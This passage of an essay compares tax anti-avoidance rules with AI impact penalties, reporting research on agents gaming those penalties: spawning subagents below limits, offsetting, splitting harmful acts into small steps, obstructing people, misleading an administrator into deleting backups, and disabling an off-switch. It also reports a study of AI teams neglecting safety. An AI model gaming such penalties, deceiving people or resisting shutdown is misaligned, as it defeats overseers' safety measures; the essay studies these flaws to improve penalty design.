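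Legislators have therefore had to write much of the attribution between companies into statutes. Constructive ownership rules, such as section 318 of the US Internal Revenue Code, treat a person as owning shares held by certain others, including spouses, children, grandchildren, parents, and companies in which the person holds at least half the value. Suppose a woman owns 60% of company X, which owns 50% of company Y, and her husband owns 25% of Y. She counts as owning 0.6 × 50% + 25% = 55% of Y, although she owns none of it directly. The calculation is mechanical and misses relationships that are not on the section 318 list, such as brothers and sisters.

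### Controlled foreign company rules

Controlled foreign company (CFC) rules attribute a foreign subsidiary's income to its parent. Without them, a multinational group can place its loans or patents in a subsidiary in a low-tax country and let the interest or royalties build up there. Clifford (2017), in *Taxing multinationals beyond borders*, describes three conditions that most of these rules share. The parent must control the subsidiary, usually through a majority of the votes. The subsidiary's tax rate must fall below a threshold. The income must be passive, meaning interest, royalties and other income that a group can move easily. The rules normally exclude profit from selling products.

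*Taxes, Profit Shifting, and the Real Activities of MNEs* (Hansen, Merlo and Wamser, 2023) illustrates how the threshold works with a French example. In it, France taxes companies at 34% and treats a country as low-tax if its rate is below 13.6%, which is 40% of the French rate. Suppose a French group has €1 million of interest income and can place it in France, in an affiliate taxed at 20%, or in one taxed at 13%.

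| Where the group places the income | Total tax without the CFC rule | Total tax with the CFC rule |
|---|---|---|
| France (34%) | €340,000 | €340,000 |
| Affiliate taxed at 20% | €200,000 | €200,000 |
| Affiliate taxed at 13% | €130,000 | €340,000 |

With the rule in force, the 13% affiliate still pays €130,000 locally. France then charges its own 34% minus a credit for the local tax, which adds €210,000. The 20% affiliate is now the cheapest place for the income. If the group can easily move the income there, its bill rises from €130,000 to €200,000, and France collects nothing.

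Real groups respond in much this way. Clifford used company accounts from 2003 to 2013, covering 22 countries with CFC rules, and sorted subsidiaries by how far their tax rate lay above or below the relevant threshold. Financial profit (mostly passive income) was about 20% of operating profit just below the threshold and more than 40% just above it. When a tax reform moved a subsidiary from above the threshold to below, its financial profit dropped by about 14%. The threshold also affected where groups opened new subsidiaries. Compared with groups that faced no CFC rule, they were 0.4 percentage points more likely to choose a country just above the threshold than one just below it, when the average chance for any one country was only 1.5%.

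Hansen and colleagues studied 202 changes in tax rates or rules that moved affiliates into or out of controlled foreign company (CFC) treatment. Falling under a CFC rule cut an affiliate's pre-tax profit by about 3.3% and its financial profit by 13.6%. Among affiliates with the largest share of financial assets, pre-tax profit fell by more than 20%. The profits moved to the next-lowest-taxed affiliate outside the rule, and the parent companies showed no significant gain.

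Clifford's findings are more favorable to the country that enforces the rule. Financial profit also rose in a group's domestic subsidiaries, and in a later version of the study Clifford estimates that roughly half of the extra tax revenue goes to the enforcing country. Hansen and colleagues measured the direct shareholder of each affected affiliate, while Clifford measured subsidiaries in the parent's home country. They disagree about how much profit returns to the home country, but both found that groups moved profit to affiliates the rule did not cover.

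Exemptions create another way to avoid the rules. In the *Cadbury Schweppes* case of 2006, the European Court of Justice allowed EU countries to apply CFC rules within the European Economic Area only to wholly artificial arrangements, which exempted subsidiaries with real staff and premises. Gschossmann and Pfrang (2026), in *Do Substance Rules Have Substance?*, found that affected groups then placed a 28% larger share of their new subsidiaries in low-tax countries. A 2016 directive brought CFC rules with similar exemptions to the remaining member states. Staff costs rose in the low-tax subsidiaries and fell in the same groups' high-tax subsidiaries, but investment in the low-tax subsidiaries did not rise. The groups had largely moved actual or reported activity to places where it earned an exemption.

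Designers should expect agents to evade any attribution rule with a sharp limit. If the rule covers only subagents above a certain size or running time, a capable agent will build subagents just below that limit.

### Translating the tests into a penalty

Designers can write most of the tax tests into a penalty, and can add one based purely on causation. Each leaves a different gap.

| Test | Closest tax rule | Version for a penalty | Main weakness |
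|---|---|---|---|
| Who earned it | *Lucas v. Earl* | Charge the agent that performs the act | The subagent performs it, so the maker pays nothing |
| Control | CFC rules | Charge the maker for agents it can direct | The maker gives up control |
| Ownership | Constructive ownership | Charge the maker for agents registered as its own | No reliable register exists |
| Benefit | *Helvering v. Horst* | Charge the maker for agents that raise its task reward | Covers people who happen to help |
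| Causation | None that goes so far | Charge the maker for all that would not have happened without it | Covers other people's free choices |

The control test would mostly repeat what AUP does, since AUP already penalizes the maker for the abilities of a subagent it can command. The test also fails in the case it should cover, because the maker in Armstrong's example avoids both the test and the AUP penalty by giving up control.

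Control is a more useful test in tax law than it is for agents, because taxpayers usually want their money back. An owner who truly gives up control of a company risks losing its profits. An agent whose reward depends on free disk space needs nothing back from its subagent, so it loses little by giving up control. This makes the subagent more like Earl's wife or Horst's son than like a foreign subsidiary. Each man was content for a relative to have the income, so the Court could not rely on his wish to keep it.

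*Horst* also suggests testing for control at an earlier time. The father no longer held the coupons when the interest was paid, but he had decided who would get it. A designer could likewise charge the maker for what it decided when it wrote the subagent's program, even if it can no longer change that program. This would cover the hardwired subagent. But to calculate the charge, the designer has to compare the world with the subagent to the world without it, which is the causation test.

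Ownership has no obvious counterpart here, because an agent does not hold shares in the programs it starts. The closest equivalent on a server is the operating system's record of which process started which. This record is easy to break on Unix-like systems, because if a process starts another and then exits, the system assigns the process left running to a different parent, usually the first process started at boot. An agent could also schedule a job for the system to run later. Contracts do not settle the matter either. On a law-journal blog, Anita Srinivasan (2026) argues that emerging liability rules for AI agents assume a single agent, while real systems pass subtasks to agents that other companies built.

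A benefit test would work on the server, because the agent collects the task reward of 10 after its subagent deletes the backups. But a colleague who clears out an old database for her own reasons also frees disk space. The test would penalize the agent for her deletions too, unless the designer can tell her apart from a subagent.

An attribution test can be useful even if it captures only part of the subagent's impact. If it captures a share *a*, delegation scores 9 − 8*aβ* and the careful route scores 6 − *β*. The careful route wins if *a* is above 1/2 at a weight of *β* = 1, or above 7/32 (about 0.22) at *β* = 4. Increasing the weight therefore helps here, although it did not when the maker's measured impact was zero. However, a maker that knows the test will choose the kind of subagent for which *a* is lowest.

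### Obstructing other people or using them

The causation test leaves few gaps, but it also penalizes the agent for the actions of people who are not subagents. Turner described this trade-off in 2018, in work that preceded AUP. Suppose an agent pushes a vase to one side, and a person who could not have broken it in its original place then decides to break it. The vase would have stayed intact had the agent done nothing, so the test counts the breakage against the agent. An agent penalized for every such consequence has a reason to stop people from acting, which Turner called clingy behaviour.

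Suppose the agent on the server takes the careful route and clears the temporary files. Another team uses the free space to replace one of its own databases, a change of 3 units that it would not have made on a full disk. If the penalty also counts this change, the agent's score at a weight of 1 falls from 5 to 2. If the agent clears the files but locks the other team out of the new space, at a measured impact of 1, it scores 6 − 1 − 1 = 4, so the penalty now rewards it for obstructing the other team.

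Turner also worked out a step-by-step comparison that leaves out what people choose to do in response to the agent. The agent then has no reason to obstruct people, but it can avoid a penalty by threatening or misleading someone into breaking the vase. The agent on the server could falsely tell an administrator that the backups are obsolete and let her delete them. Excusing an agent from all human choices therefore works only if the agent cannot manipulate or coerce the people around it.

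One reader thought the first half of the trade-off was overstated, arguing that immobilizing people is itself a very large effect, so an agent penalized for human reactions might just avoid undue influence. Turner did not see how to count "stopping people from having effects" as an effect without giving the agent a strong incentive to offset. The reader's point has some force against extreme obstruction, but less against small acts like locking a folder, which may incur a smaller penalty than the reaction they prevent.

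An intermediate rule could charge the agent when it forces a person at gunpoint to break something, but not when the person freely chooses to break it. Turner doubted that anyone could draw this line without value judgments about which kinds of influence are acceptable. He guessed that a better formula would use something like the Shapley value, which divides a joint result among the parties that produced it.

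### Telling a subagent from a boulder

Charging an agent for what its subagents do, but not for what other people do, requires a definition of a subagent. Armstrong's example in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* shows why this is hard. In his gridworld, the subagent passes right beside the red button. Ideally, the penalty would include the subagent's option to turn south and press it, but the subagent may be a mindless object that just rolls straight ahead, such as a boulder the agent pushed down the corridor.

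To calculate the excess power of the maker and subagent together, a designer needs a list of policies that the subagent could have followed. No such list exists for the boulder, because its momentum fixes its path and nobody knows what it would mean for it to have decided to turn south. A hardwired subagent's program fixes its path just as firmly, so any list of its possible policies is somewhat arbitrary.

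The example is more damaging to AUP than to measures of what has actually changed. If the boulder crushes a vase, relative reachability can register the broken vase without deciding whether a boulder is an agent. AUP depends on what could happen, so its designer needs the list of things that count as agents. Tax law largely avoids this problem because CFC rules attribute income that a subsidiary has already received, and a public register lists the companies that exist.

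### Subagents that inherit the penalty

Another approach leaves the maker's penalty unchanged and gives each subagent its own penalty. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* includes this in a design where an agent has five objectives: to wait for human approval, keep its off-switch working, tell the truth, have low impact and do its task. The low-impact objective is a version of AUP for agents that cannot observe the whole state of the world. The objectives' weights, *α*₁ to *α*₅, decrease by enough at each step that success at the task cannot make up for a safety failure.

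The agent can run a spawn command, which starts a new process with a given program. Nayebi counts an agent as corrigible only if every subagent it spawns is also corrigible at all later times. To ensure this, Nayebi defines the command so that each new process inherits the five objectives. This addresses the problem with the *Earl* test, because the penalty now applies to the subagent that performs the act.

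The main theorem for agents that act over many rounds limits the probability that the agent ever acts without approval, lies or takes an irreversible step:

$$\Pr(\text{failure}) \le \varepsilon \cdot C \cdot \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^{-t}$$

*T* is the number of rounds and *γ* the discount factor. The error *ε* combines mistakes in the learned objectives with mistakes in planning. Larger safety margins, which the designer sets through the weights, make *C* smaller.

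The assumptions are demanding. Every margin has to exceed 2*Wγ*/(1 − *γ*), where *W* is the sum of the first four weights plus the most that the task can add in one round. The margin for low impact is at most *α*₄, and *W* is more than 4*α*₄ because the first three weights are all larger than the fourth. The condition can therefore hold only if

$$\frac{8\gamma}{1-\gamma} < 1, \quad \text{that is,} \quad \gamma < \frac{1}{9}$$

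Such an agent values a reward one round away at less than a ninth of the same reward now. For any *γ* that small, the sum in the bound exceeds 7,000 after five rounds, so the guarantee is weak for long tasks unless the errors are extremely small. Nayebi presents the framework as a guide to what developers should estimate, not as a ready solution for current language models.

The theorem also assumes that subagents inherit their objectives and does not derive this from the agent's incentives. Nayebi proves that once somebody has overwritten the inherited objectives, no algorithm can decide, for every possible agent, whether it will ever misbehave, though checks over a fixed number of steps remain feasible. A maker might also avoid the spawn command, as Armstrong's robot does when it assembles a subagent from spare parts. And if each subagent is penalized only for its own impact, a maker can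 split a large impact among many subagents, as Bowater split its land sale.

### Responsibility in teams of AI agents

Delegation can weaken safety even when no agent is trying to escape a penalty. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight coders. They tested five of Anthropic's Claude models, and every agent in a team ran on the same model. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of at most $1,000 per patient. No program could do both on the data provided, so each one showed how its builders had weighed lives against money.

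The researchers ran most combinations of model and set-up about 30 times. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs built by teams than for programs built by a single agent. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. How a model behaved on its own was therefore a poor guide to how a team of its copies would behave.

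Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. They had another Claude model read the transcripts and note whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Across the five models, a single agent's advantage over a team averaged 24 points. It shrank to 4 when the researchers controlled for those three behaviours, which therefore accounted for 84% of it. On the recommender task the link was weaker and consistent only for Opus 4.7.

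Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, and neither did telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the whole system's safety. Making one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked better. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager. On the sepsis task, this combination raised the share of cases caught by 32 percentage points over the ordinary team, to slightly above the single agent's level.

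This favours charging one agent for the combined result and giving it the power to correct that result, rather than dividing the charge among all the agents involved. The evidence is indirect because Srinivasan and colleagues assigned responsibility through instructions rather than rewards. They also tested only Claude models, and their agents were cooperative, whereas a maker under a side-effect penalty would have a reason to appoint a safety lead that does nothing.

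## Undoing measured effects and which offsetting should count

An agent can also lower its penalty without a subagent, by taking further action that makes the world look more like the baseline. This is called offsetting. It is sometimes what a careful worker would do, such as closing a door on the way out, but it can also destroy the result that the designer wanted.

### The vase on the conveyor belt

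Krakovna and colleagues built a small gridworld to isolate harmful offsetting. A vase rides on a conveyor belt and will break if it reaches the end. The agent earns a reward of 50 for taking the vase off the belt, and the episode lasts 20 steps. The designer wants the agent to move the vase and then stay put.

Under the inaction baseline, the agent does better by putting the vase back on the belt after collecting the reward of 50. If it had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase soon counts as a deviation from the baseline, and the agent is penalized for it at every remaining step. Once the returned vase breaks, the world matches the baseline again and the penalties stop.

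Suppose the penalty for the deviation is 2 per step and 15 steps remain. If the agent leaves the vase alone, the total penalty is 30. If it puts the vase back, the total is perhaps 6, for the few steps before the vase breaks. Lowering the penalty weight shrinks both totals but does not change which is smaller. Moving does not reduce the agent's reward in this gridworld, so even a tiny penalty gives it a reason to break the vase.

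The researchers trained agents with tabular Q-learning, which stores a separate value estimate for each action in each state. They combined the three baselines with three deviation measures: relative reachability, the attainable-utility measure behind AUP, and unreachability, which depends only on how hard it is to get back to the baseline state. They also varied whether slow-to-reach states counted for less (discounting) and whether the penalty covered only losses or gains as well. For each penalty they tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300, kept the one that performed best, and averaged the results over 20 random seeds. With the inaction baseline, most of the agents put the vase back:

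| Deviation measure | Discounting | What the penalty covers | Did the agent put the vase back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | Yes | Difficulty of return | Yes |
| Unreachability | No | Difficulty of return | No |
| Relative reachability | Yes | Losses | Yes |
| Relative reachability | Yes | Gains and losses | Yes |
| Relative reachability | No | Losses | No |
| Relative reachability | No | Gains and losses | Yes |
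| Attainable utility | Yes | Losses | Sometimes |
| Attainable utility | Yes | Gains and losses | Yes |

On a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 is a broken vase, an agent with no penalty scored 0.98. An agent with the discounted relative reachability penalty and the inaction baseline scored 0, so here the penalty caused the damage.

The two clear exceptions arise because, without discounting, a measure that covers only losses gives zero penalty for any reversible act. Taking a vase off a belt is reversible, since the agent can always put it back, so there is no penalty to offset. But the same measure also gives zero penalty for any mess the agent could still clean up, even if it never does.

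No agent put the vase back under the starting-state baseline, which contains an intact vase. But under that baseline, agents using relative reachability or attainable utility took the sushi off the belt in the restaurant test. Agents using the stepwise inaction baseline passed both tests with every measure.

### Charging for every step

Under the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized for moving the vase only once, in the step when it earns the reward of 50, and leaving it there adds no further penalty. Putting it back would be a new change, and with no-op forecasts the agent would be penalized for the breakage.

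Turner (2018), in *Towards a New Impact Measure*, proved a general version of this for an early form of AUP. Let Δ*ᵢ*,*ₜ* be the change that action *t* makes, compared with a no-op, to the agent's ability on auxiliary goal *i*, and let *P*ₙ be the total penalty after *n* actions. Leaving out scaling factors,

$$P_{n+1} = P_n + \sum_i \big|\Delta_{i,n+1}\big| \ \ge\ P_n$$

An absolute value is never negative, so no later action can reduce the total. The lemma covers only offsetting after the fact, and Turner noted that an agent might still arrange the offset in advance.

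A penalty on the end state behaves differently. In a world where nothing changes by itself, it depends on the absolute value of the sum of the changes, which can be much smaller than the sum of their absolute values:

$$\Big|\sum_t \Delta_{i,t}\Big| \ \le\ \sum_t \big|\Delta_{i,t}\big|$$

A change and its reversal cancel on the left and add up on the right.

*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) tested the idea on a similar conveyor belt. The agent earned 1 point for rescuing the vase, but lost 2 points on a hidden score if it then put the vase back. AUP passed the test, but a variant that used the inaction baseline failed.

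The company server example shows a drawback of this protection. Suppose an archive now holds a copy of the other team's backups. The agent deletes the backups, gets a reward of 10 for freeing space, and then restores them from the archive, which fills the disk again. Restoring them undoes 7 of the 8 units of measured impact. The last unit represents the hours in which the team would have lost its data if the disk had failed. If the penalty applies to the end state, the agent scores 10 − 1 = 9, although the disk is as full as before. If the penalty applies to each step, the agent scores 10 − 8 − 7 = −5.

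Honest repairs incur just as large a penalty. Suppose the agent takes the careful route but deletes another team's settings files by mistake. The files are tiny, so deleting them frees almost no space, but their loss also measures 8, and restoring them undoes 7 of that.

| What the agent does | Score with a penalty on the end state | Score with a penalty on each step |
|---|---|---|
| Clears temporary files | 5 | 5 |
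| Deletes the backups and leaves them deleted | 2 | 2 |
| Deletes the backups, collects the reward, restores them | 9 | −5 |
| Clears temporary files, deletes the settings by mistake, leaves them deleted | −3 | −3 |
| Clears temporary files, deletes the settings by mistake, restores them | 4 | −10 |

A penalty on each step removes the incentive to offset, but it also discourages the agent from repairing its own mistakes. Changing the penalty's weight does not help, because at any weight above zero the agent is penalized more for making the repair than for doing nothing.

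### The door that the agent should close

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) showed the same weakness with an agent whose task is to go to the store. The agent has to open the front door to leave, and it should close the door behind it because otherwise the wind will knock over a vase inside.

Even with no-op forecasts, the stepwise baseline gives the agent no reason to close the door after opening it. When the agent opens the door, the forecast includes a broken vase, and the agent receives a penalty immediately. The penalty is the same whether or not the agent closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so the next baseline includes the breakage. The inaction baseline still has a closed door and an intact vase, so under it the agent can avoid a penalty by closing the door.

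In *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, Krakovna (writing as Vika, 2020) describes an agent that accelerates a car, which then keeps rolling by default toward a red light and a pedestrian. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent has no incentive to brake. Armstrong commented that a penalty needs some knowledge of which changes matter, because startling a pigeon off the road is harmless. Krakovna replied that the baseline should encourage the agent to undo both effects, and that the deviation measure should give more weight to hitting the pedestrian because it removes more options.

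Closing the door and putting the vase back on the belt are both offsetting, so a designer needs a way to tell them apart. Krakovna and colleagues distinguish them by whether the effect being undone is part of the task's objective. The designer wants the vase off the belt, so the agent should not put it back. Opening the door is only a means of getting to the store and lets in an unwanted draught, so the agent should close it afterwards.

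### Rewards for future tasks

The 2020 paper replaces the penalty with a reward for keeping future tasks possible. The agent assumes it will later get another task in the same environment, which could be to reach any state. If it breaks a vase now, it cannot do a later task of putting flowers in that vase. A future task that would take *n* steps is worth *γⁿ*, where *γ* is the discount factor, and the agent receives a fraction of the average value over all possible future tasks.

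On its own, this reward would lead the agent to take the sushi from the customer, because eaten sushi makes some future tasks impossible. Krakovna and colleagues therefore add an imaginary second agent that has done nothing since the start. Both agents attempt the future task, and the reward arrives only when both have finished. In a world without randomness, the task is then worth

$$V_i = \gamma^{\max(n,\,n')}$$

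where *n*′ is the number of steps that the second agent needs. Suppose *γ* is 0.9 and the second agent needs three steps. If the real agent has made a mess and needs five, the task is worth 0.590 instead of 0.729. If it needs only two, the value stays at 0.729, so it gains nothing by improving on the baseline. Without randomness, the incentives are the same as those of relative reachability, and the researchers proved that no policy earns more of this extra reward than doing nothing does.

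They use the inaction baseline so that the agent has a reason to close the door. This brings back the problem of the vase on the belt, which they propose to solve by having the designer write a task reward for every state in which the vase is intact, rather than a single reward for removing it. They think it reasonable to expect a designer to describe what counts as finishing the task.

On the server, the designer could reward free disk space only if it remains at the end. Deleting and restoring the backups would then score 0 − 1 = −1 instead of 9. Restoring the settings after a mistake would still score 4, compared with −3 for leaving them deleted, so the agent has a reason to restore them.

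In the experiments, an exact version of the method avoided every side effect in three gridworlds and did not take the sushi. Without the imaginary second agent, it took the sushi every time. A neural-network approximation was less reliable. In the hardest puzzle, with three boxes, it caused 1.04 side effects per episode, compared with 3 for an agent without the extra reward. None of these gridworlds tested offsetting, so the argument about the door rests on a worked example.

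For tasks with only occasional rewards, Vika also suggests keeping the inaction baseline but restarting it from the current state whenever the agent earns a reward. After the rescue, the new baseline contains the intact vase, so the agent has no reason to put it back. In the store example, the agent earns no reward until the errand is over, so it still has a reason to close the door on the way. However, any damage that remains when the agent earns the reward becomes part of the new baseline, and the agent then has no reason to repair it.

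### Protecting the consequences of the task

Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to relying on the task reward:

- A finished task can have harmful consequences. If the reward for keeping it finished is large enough to prevent offsetting, it may also be large enough for the agent to accept the harm.
- Many tasks have no finished state. The agent earns reward bit by bit, as when it runs a chemical plant.
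- An agent that earns reward for as long as the task stays finished has a reason to prevent anyone from shutting it down.

The server example illustrates the first objection. Suppose there are no temporary files to clear, and the agent earns 10 only if the space stays free. It will delete the backups and leave them deleted, for a score of 2, because restoring them would lower its score to −1.

The 2019 experiments make the concern about shutdown more serious. Krakovna and colleagues also tested whether agents would disable an off-switch. With the inaction baseline, agents trained with relative reachability or attainable utility disabled it when the penalty covered only losses, but not when it covered gains too. Every version that covered gains led the agent to put the vase back in the vase test, so no version of either measure passed both tests under this baseline. The future-task reward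 gives the same incentives as the losses-only version of relative reachability, so it offers no obvious protection for the off-switch.

Lindner and colleagues conclude that offsetting is unsolved and propose a causal test. The designer draws a graph of what causes what and marks the goal state. The goal state's effects count as consequences of the task, and the baseline should keep the agent from interfering with them. The agent may undo its other effects. In the conveyor-belt example, the vase survives because the goal state has it off the belt, so the agent must not undo its survival. On the trip to the store, the breakage is caused by the open door rather than by arriving at the store, so the agent may close the door.

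On the server, the goal is free space, and its consequences include room for new work. The missing backups result from the deletion, not from the free space. The agent could therefore restore the backups to a different disk, but it could not fill the original disk again. If it restored them to a different disk, it would deserve its score of 9, because the other team would have its backups and the space would still be free.

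The proposal needs a causal graph, which designers rarely have outside small simulations, and it works only for tasks with a goal state. Lindner and colleagues suggest that causal influence diagrams, which show how an agent's decisions affect its rewards, might help extend it to other tasks, but leave this open. A rule that protects every consequence of a task would also protect the bad ones. If the free space lets a stalled program restart and send thousands of duplicate emails, the rule would stop the agent from cancelling them.

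### Straddles

Tax law also needs rules for when one act cancels another. Losses reduce a taxpayer's bill, so investors have tried to report losses they have not really suffered. One method is the straddle, a pair of positions whose values move in opposite directions. The New York State Bar Association's *Tax Section Report 513* describes an investor who holds one contract to buy gold in July and another to sell gold in August. When the gold price changes, one contract gains roughly what the other loses.

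The investor can close the losing contract in December, deduct the loss, and keep the winning contract until January. The tax bill falls this year although the investor is hardly any poorer. ThinkAdvisor's *What rules regarding loss deferral and wash sales apply* (2024), a guide for financial advisers, describes an investor in a similar scheme who took large losses in one year and pushed the matching gains into later years, but could not deduct the losses.

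Congress added a specific rule in 1981. Under section 1092 of the Internal Revenue Code, a loss on one position counts only to the extent that it exceeds the unrecognized gain on the offsetting positions, meaning gain that the investor has not yet had to report. If *L* is the loss and *G* the unrecognized gain, then

$$\text{Deductible loss} = \max(L - G,\ 0)$$

The investor carries the rest forward to the next year, when the same test applies again. In an example from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), a taxpayer closes one position at a loss of $11 while the other has an unrecognized gain of $5 at the end of the year. The taxpayer can deduct $6 that year and carries the other $5 forward. If the gain were $11, none of the loss would be deductible that year.

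Replacing one of the contracts does not get around the rule. In another example, a taxpayer closes a position at a $10 loss and opens a similar one the next day. At the end of the year, the new position has a $10 unrecognized gain, so the taxpayer must defer the whole loss. But if the taxpayer closes both original positions, one at a $10 gain and the other at a $10 loss, the taxpayer can claim the loss because the gain is also on the tax return.

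Positions are offsetting if holding one causes a "substantial diminution" of the risk of loss from the other. According to ThinkAdvisor's *What is a tax straddle* (2024), ordinary diversification does not make positions offsetting unless they are balanced. The law presumes that certain pairs are offsetting, such as those the seller markets that way, but the taxpayer can rebut the presumption. A spouse's positions count as the taxpayer's own.

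### Wash sales

An investor can also sell shares at a loss and promptly buy them back. The wash-sale rule, section 1091 of the Internal Revenue Code, denies a tax deduction for the loss if the investor buys "substantially identical" securities within 30 days before or after the sale. In the IRS's *Case Study 1*, a taxpayer buys 100 shares for $1,000, sells them for $750 and buys 100 shares of the same stock for $800 within 30 days. The taxpayer cannot deduct the $250 loss but adds it to the cost of the new shares, raising their cost for tax purposes to $1,050.

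The loss is therefore only postponed. If the taxpayer later sells the new shares for $1,100, the taxable gain is $50. This matches the real profit on all four trades, because the taxpayer has paid $1,800 in total and received $1,850.

An investor can avoid the rule by waiting 31 days, but would miss any rise in the share price during that time. The wait is therefore a rough test of whether the investor has really given up the risk of owning the shares. Section 1092 uses a more direct test of risk, which is whether one position protects the taxpayer against losses on another.

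### Applying these rules to a penalty

Both tax rules prevent a taxpayer from counting one half of a cancelled pair without the other. The agent that deletes and restores the backups counts only one half when its penalty depends on the end state. It keeps the full reward for freeing the space but receives almost no penalty for the deletion, because it has restored the backups.

A designer could copy the formula for straddles. Suppose the agent pays for an effect when it causes it, and may later receive credit for undoing it. Let *u* be the penalty on the part of the effect that the agent undoes, and *g* the reward that it still holds from that same effect. Then

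$$\text{Credit} = \max(u - g,\ 0)$$

When the agent restores the backups, *u* is 7 and *g* is 10, so it receives no credit. Its score is 10 − 8 = 2, below the careful route's 5. When it restores the settings it deleted by mistake, *g* is 0 because deleting them earned it nothing. It receives the full credit of 7 and scores 6 − 1 − 8 + 7 = 4. Under the same formula, the agent also receives full credit for closing the door, since it earns nothing from the draught. It can receive no credit for putting the vase back if the reward for rescuing it is large enough.

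The hard part is calculating *g*. A tax authority can calculate an investor's unrecognized gain because the investor's positions have market prices and appear in brokers' records, but no such record shows which effect earned an agent's reward. The designer has to know whether the agent would still have earned the reward without a given effect, which is the causal problem that Lindner and colleagues leave open for tasks without a goal state. A designer could probably work this out for a simple task like freeing disk space, but it would be much harder for a long task with many small rewards.

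A penalty can also count risk, at least where the designer can forecast it. While the backups are missing, the other team could lose its data in a disk failure, so the agent has exposed the team to risk even if it restores every file before anything goes wrong. If the chance of a failure in those hours is 1% and the loss would measure 100 units, the expected harm is 1 unit. That impact remains in the example after the restoration, and a penalty that only compared the files at the start and the end would miss it.

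The tax rules are also gentler on honest people than the stepwise baseline is on an honest agent. An investor who sells shares and then genuinely changes their mind is still subject to the wash-sale rule, but usually gets the benefit of the loss later. Under a penalty on each step, an agent that repairs a mistake loses 7 permanently. A designer who cannot tell whether a repair is honest could withhold the credit until the end of the task and release it once a person has checked that the agent's work is still in place.

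## Treating a series of steps as one act

Restoring the deleted backups cancelled an earlier step. An agent can also gain by splitting one harmful act into small steps, if the penalty applies to each step separately. Taxpayers split transactions in a similar way, and courts respond with the step-transaction doctrine, which lets them tax formally separate steps as the single transaction they form. The Tax Adviser's *Step Transaction Doctrine* quotes a US Tax Court description of a taxpayer who travels from point A to point D and stops at B and C only to change the tax. A court may then disregard or rearrange the stops.

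### Eight deletions under a free allowance

Almost anything an agent does changes something, so a designer may want to ignore trivial changes. Suppose the agent on the server may cause 1 unit of impact per action for free and pays only for the excess. With *d*ₜ for the measured impact of action *t*, the total penalty is

$$\beta \sum_t \max(d_t - 1,\ 0)$$

At a weight of 1, deleting all the backups at once incurs a penalty of 7 and scores 3. The agent can instead delete them in eight batches with an impact of 1 each. No batch exceeds the allowance, so the penalty is zero.

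| Route | Total impact | Score with an allowance per action | Score with one allowance for the whole series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear temporary files | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Delete the backups at once | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Delete them in four batches | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Delete them in eight batches | 8 | 10 | 3 |

Splitting the deletion into five or more batches scores better than the careful route, and no penalty weight deters an agent that uses eight. Penalizing the square of each impact has the same flaw even without an allowance, because one deletion would incur a penalty of 8² = 64 and eight small ones would incur a total of 8.

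Treating the batches as one act solves the problem in the table, but the designer then needs a rule for which actions belong together. American courts have been working on such a rule since the 1930s.

### Three American tests

In *Penrod v. Commissioner* (1987), the U.S. Tax Court described three tests and noted that none is universally accepted. The narrowest is the binding-commitment test, which joins two steps only if the parties were already bound to take the later step when they took the earlier one.

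The binding commitment test goes back to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Commissioner v. Gordon* (1968). Pacific Telephone moved part of its business into a new subsidiary, Northwest. In 1961 it let its own shareholders buy about 57% of Northwest at $16 a share, when the market price was around $26, and in 1963 it offered them the other 43%. Shareholders would have owed no tax on the discount if Pacific had distributed at least 80% of Northwest. The Gordons, who had bought 256 shares in 1961, argued that the two offerings together met this requirement. The Court disagreed, because in 1961 Pacific had said only that it expected to sell the rest within about three years, without promising an amount, date or price. The Court reasoned that nobody should have to wait indefinitely for later events to learn how a transaction will be taxed.

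The test makes tax predictable, but a taxpayer can avoid it by leaving the last step formally optional. The Tax Adviser notes that courts have seldom applied the test.

The other two tests come up in a pair of cases about restaurant owners who exchanged their businesses for McDonald's shares and then sold the shares. The exchange was tax-free only if the owners kept a substantial investment in the combined company. If the exchange and the sale counted as one transaction, the owners had in effect sold their businesses for cash.

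Under the interdependence test, a court asks whether the earlier step would have been fruitless without the later one. *McDonald's Restaurants of Illinois v. Commissioner* (1982), decided by the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, involved a merger in which a group of owners wanted cash and McDonald's wanted to pay in shares for accounting reasons. They settled on shares that the group could sell in a public offering planned for June 1973. The merger closed on April 1, but the share price then fell, McDonald's postponed the offering, and the group sold nearly all its shares in October. McDonald's wanted the merger and the sale treated as a single taxable purchase, which would give its subsidiaries larger depreciation deductions. The Tax Court refused because no contract obliged the group to sell. The Seventh Circuit reversed, finding that the merger would never have taken place without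 the guarantee that the group could sell.

The end-result test, the broadest, joins steps that the parties intended from the outset to be parts of one plan. The Penrod family received 106,464 McDonald's shares for their restaurants in May 1975 and sold about 90% of them the following January. This time the tax authority wanted the exchange and the sale joined. The U.S. Tax Court kept them separate because it believed that Jack Penrod, who led the family's negotiations, had meant to keep his shares. He had never asked for cash, and he passed up his first chance to demand a sale. As late as October he told a bank that he would keep about $2 million of the stock. Courts still use the tests, but Treasury regulations have since relaxed the rule on continued investment, so the exchange in the 1982 case would probably now be tax-free, as the Penrods' was.

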